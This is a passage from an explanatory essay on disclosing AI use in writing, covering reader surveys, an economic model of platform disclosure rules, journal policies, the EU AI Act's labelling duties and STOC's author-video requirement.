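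That figure applies to only one combination of circumstances, in which the writer couldn't have produced the text without AI, made little effort, gave the AI little direction and used its output only indirectly. The published results imply about 52% lower odds on average across all the combinations. If the writer in the first combination had directed the AI closely, the gap would almost disappear.

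Readers saw less need for disclosure when the writer could have managed without AI, had steered it towards a definite goal, or had copied little of its text. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a clear difference. The consultant could have written her chapters herself, and she gave the chatbot her own notes, so by these standards her client has less reason to expect disclosure than if she had let it take the lead. But much of the chatbot's wording remained in the text he received, which gives him more reason to expect it. The imaginary writers had no fee or reputation at stake, so real writers may well be more reluctant to disclose.

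### When requiring disclosure pays for a platform

A rule can also carry penalties. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform such as YouTube that must decide whether to require disclosure or rely on its own AI detector.

Each creator in the model makes one item, by hand or with AI. Handmade items have a quality of 1, while AI items have a quality of v and cost less to make. Higher-quality items bring in more revenue, and the platform keeps a share of that revenue. Viewers who see an AI label value the item at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators, so audiences range from those that reject AI work to those that hardly mind it.

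Without a disclosure rule, the detector catches and labels AI items with probability β. Viewers give the rest full value, so a creator who uses AI can expect a value of

βfv + (1 − β)v

With a rule, a creator who discloses gets fv for certain. One who hides the AI can expect

β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

Here k, a number below 1, is the further loss of trust if the platform catches her, and p is the platform's penalty. After deducting the platform's share and her costs, she compares these values with what she would earn by making the item herself.

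The next table shows two cases, calculated with the numbers behind the paper's charts. The detector catches 60% of AI items, and viewers take a further 20% off the value of an item if its creator was caught hiding AI. The platform keeps 30% of revenue, and handmade items cost 0.5 to make. The table also assumes that AI halves this cost and that the platform sets the most profitable penalty.

| | Equal quality, no rule | Equal quality, rule | AI 50% better, no rule | AI 50% better, rule |
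|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who avoid AI | 40% | 64% | 5% | 32% |
| Creators who use AI and disclose it | None | 36% | None | 47% |
| Creators who use AI and don't disclose it | 60% | None | 95% | 21% |
| Average revenue per item | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Average profit per creator | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

When AI work is only as good as handmade work, the disclosure rule raises revenue because creators whose audiences dislike AI go back to working by hand. But when AI work is much better, the rule drives good items off the platform and revenue falls. Deterring everyone from hiding AI use is then too costly for the platform. Creators whose audiences are most hostile to AI avoid it, those whose audiences are friendliest to it disclose it, and those in between hide it.

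With these numbers, requiring disclosure is worthwhile when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36 times human quality. If AI saves only a tenth of the cost, the range narrows to between 0.93 and 1.07. Wu and colleagues write that at low quality, disclosure mainly discourages people from adopting AI. But their formulas imply that below the range, nobody uses AI even without the rule, so requiring disclosure has no effect.

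"Optimal" here means most profitable for the platform. In the model, the rule always lowers creators' total profit, even when the platform gains. The model assumes that viewers never suspect unlabelled work, that creators get no credit for disclosing AI use voluntarily, and that anyone wrongly flagged can clear their name at no cost. Suspicious viewers or some credit for honesty would make hiding AI use less attractive. The model also assumes that quality stays the same whether or not creators expect a label, although in earlier experiments many of the designers who expected one put less of themselves into the work.

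### Should journals require disclosure?

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) doesn't require authors to disclose AI use, and its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, explained why in a 2026 editorial. According to Turner's (2026) summary in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, authors are responsible for what they publish however they wrote it, but should still report AI used to conduct the research in the methods section. The journal seems to have changed its policy, since a review described in ACC's 2024 article *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* cited JACC as an example of a journal requiring authors to disclose AI use in writing.

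Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, agrees with the editorial and adds that a disclosure doesn't help a reviewer check whether the results support the conclusions. He argues that detectors can't enforce a rule, because they can't tell whether an author asked a chatbot for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself. In his view, honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones leave the box unticked. He also thinks that a disclosure makes reviewers suspicious before they have read the paper, and that a statement that no AI was used makes them suspect a lie. Mohapatra and Pruthi, who favour better disclosure rules, add that honest authors who admit to help with translation can reveal that they aren't native English speakers, which may expose them to bias.

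Other medical editors have kept or tightened their requirements. According to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, JAMA's August 2026 guidance requires specific disclosure where applicable. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* that authors should disclose whether and how they used AI and that editors should ask, though it warns that some authors may not tell them.

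The main argument for requiring disclosure is that readers have a right to know how a text was made. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who argue that hiding AI use distorts the scientific record by masking who did which part of the work. Holding authors responsible for errors doesn't tell readers where to look for them. In a survey of over 6,000 people that Fang and colleagues cite, 93.8% of news readers hoped journalists would disclose their AI use.

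Defenders of disclosure rules can also argue that the rules are fairer to candid authors, who otherwise compete with others who keep quiet about using AI. If everyone has to answer the same question, candid authors don't stand out as AI users, though their honesty no longer sets them apart. As Mohapatra and Pruthi note, a written record can also help them later if a detector overstates how much AI they used.

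Requiring disclosure might also make AI use seem normal. If people distrust AI use partly because it seems unusual, thousands of routine statements should gradually reduce the penalty. One participant in the DAISY sessions had seen uses of AI that she found "more admirable than judgable", and wanted statements to let authors show their skill in using it. The normalization argument is the most speculative of the three, since the penalty for creative writing didn't fade as AI use spread.

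The fairness argument for mandatory disclosure depends on most authors complying. When only about 6% of submissions contain a disclosure, the few authors who comply face most of the suspicion, and JACC's policy seems to treat them more fairly. The argument that readers have a right to know is stronger, especially where AI could have changed the results. But JACC still wants authors to report that kind of use, and many journals that require disclosure exempt proofreading, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether authors should have to disclose using AI to draft the argument or the discussion.

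Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a compromise based on their survey. Authors would have to disclose AI help with synthetic data, theoretical frameworks and new hypotheses. Journals would recommend disclosure for drafting parts of a paper and leave it optional for editing. In the proposed statement, authors would also list which of the tasks subject to mandatory disclosure they did without AI. This might deter authors who would leave out their AI use but hesitate to lie about it.

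Turner hasn't fully resolved the question. He still makes his students disclose AI use because he wants to know what they practised, but he can't tell, even from an accurate statement, whether they learned anything.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations that use AI to label certain deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*. Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form.

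The labelling duty for text applies to material published to inform the public. The Act exempts uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime. It also exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, counts four ways for publishers to avoid the label.

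The consultant's report probably falls outside the rule, because she is sending it to one client and not informing the public. Even if the client published it, her revisions and her firm's responsibility for the text might well exempt it. The Romanian business magazine Capital also reports that firms don't have to label everything they draft with AI.

Under the exemption for reviewed text, largely AI-written text can go unlabelled if an editor has checked it. Readers may therefore take a label to mean that nobody checked the text, as many already assume about AI-labelled headlines. This gives a newspaper that carefully edits AI drafts a reason not to label them voluntarily, since readers might think it published them unchecked.

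Reports differ on when the duties began. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) also gives 2 August, but BriefTea, a news digest, says providers and users of AI must mark AI output from 2 December. The later date appears to be the end of a grace period for adding machine-readable marks to the output of AI systems that were already on the market. If so, the duty to label text had applied for four months by December 2026.

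### Asking authors to explain their work

For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the paper. AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

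STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk in person. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. If the authors don't upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

Even with the video, STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive AI use, though not minor copy-editing. The committee also suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if only to state that the authors used no AI. If most authors did this, leaving the paragraph out would start to look suspicious.

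Anyone can type that they take full responsibility for a paper, as the 95 identical ICLR statements show. But explaining a proof on video for half an hour is fairly easy for someone who understands it and hard for someone who doesn't, so the video comes close to meeting Spence's condition for a credible signal. It shows that the author understands the proof, but not that she is honest or came up with it herself. An author who had AI find the whole proof, and then studied it until she could teach it, should still be able to explain it well.

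The signal is imperfect because an author could memorise a script that a chatbot wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. Nervous speakers and people with weak English may also understand their work but explain it badly. Videos take much longer to check than a written statement. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the conference received in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

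The consultant's client could get similar evidence more easily by asking her to explain the cost model and interrupting when something isn't clear. If she can't say why closing one warehouse saves more than closing the other, he has a problem no matter who wrote the chapter. He still won't know how much of the prose is hers if she explains it well, but he may care less about that.
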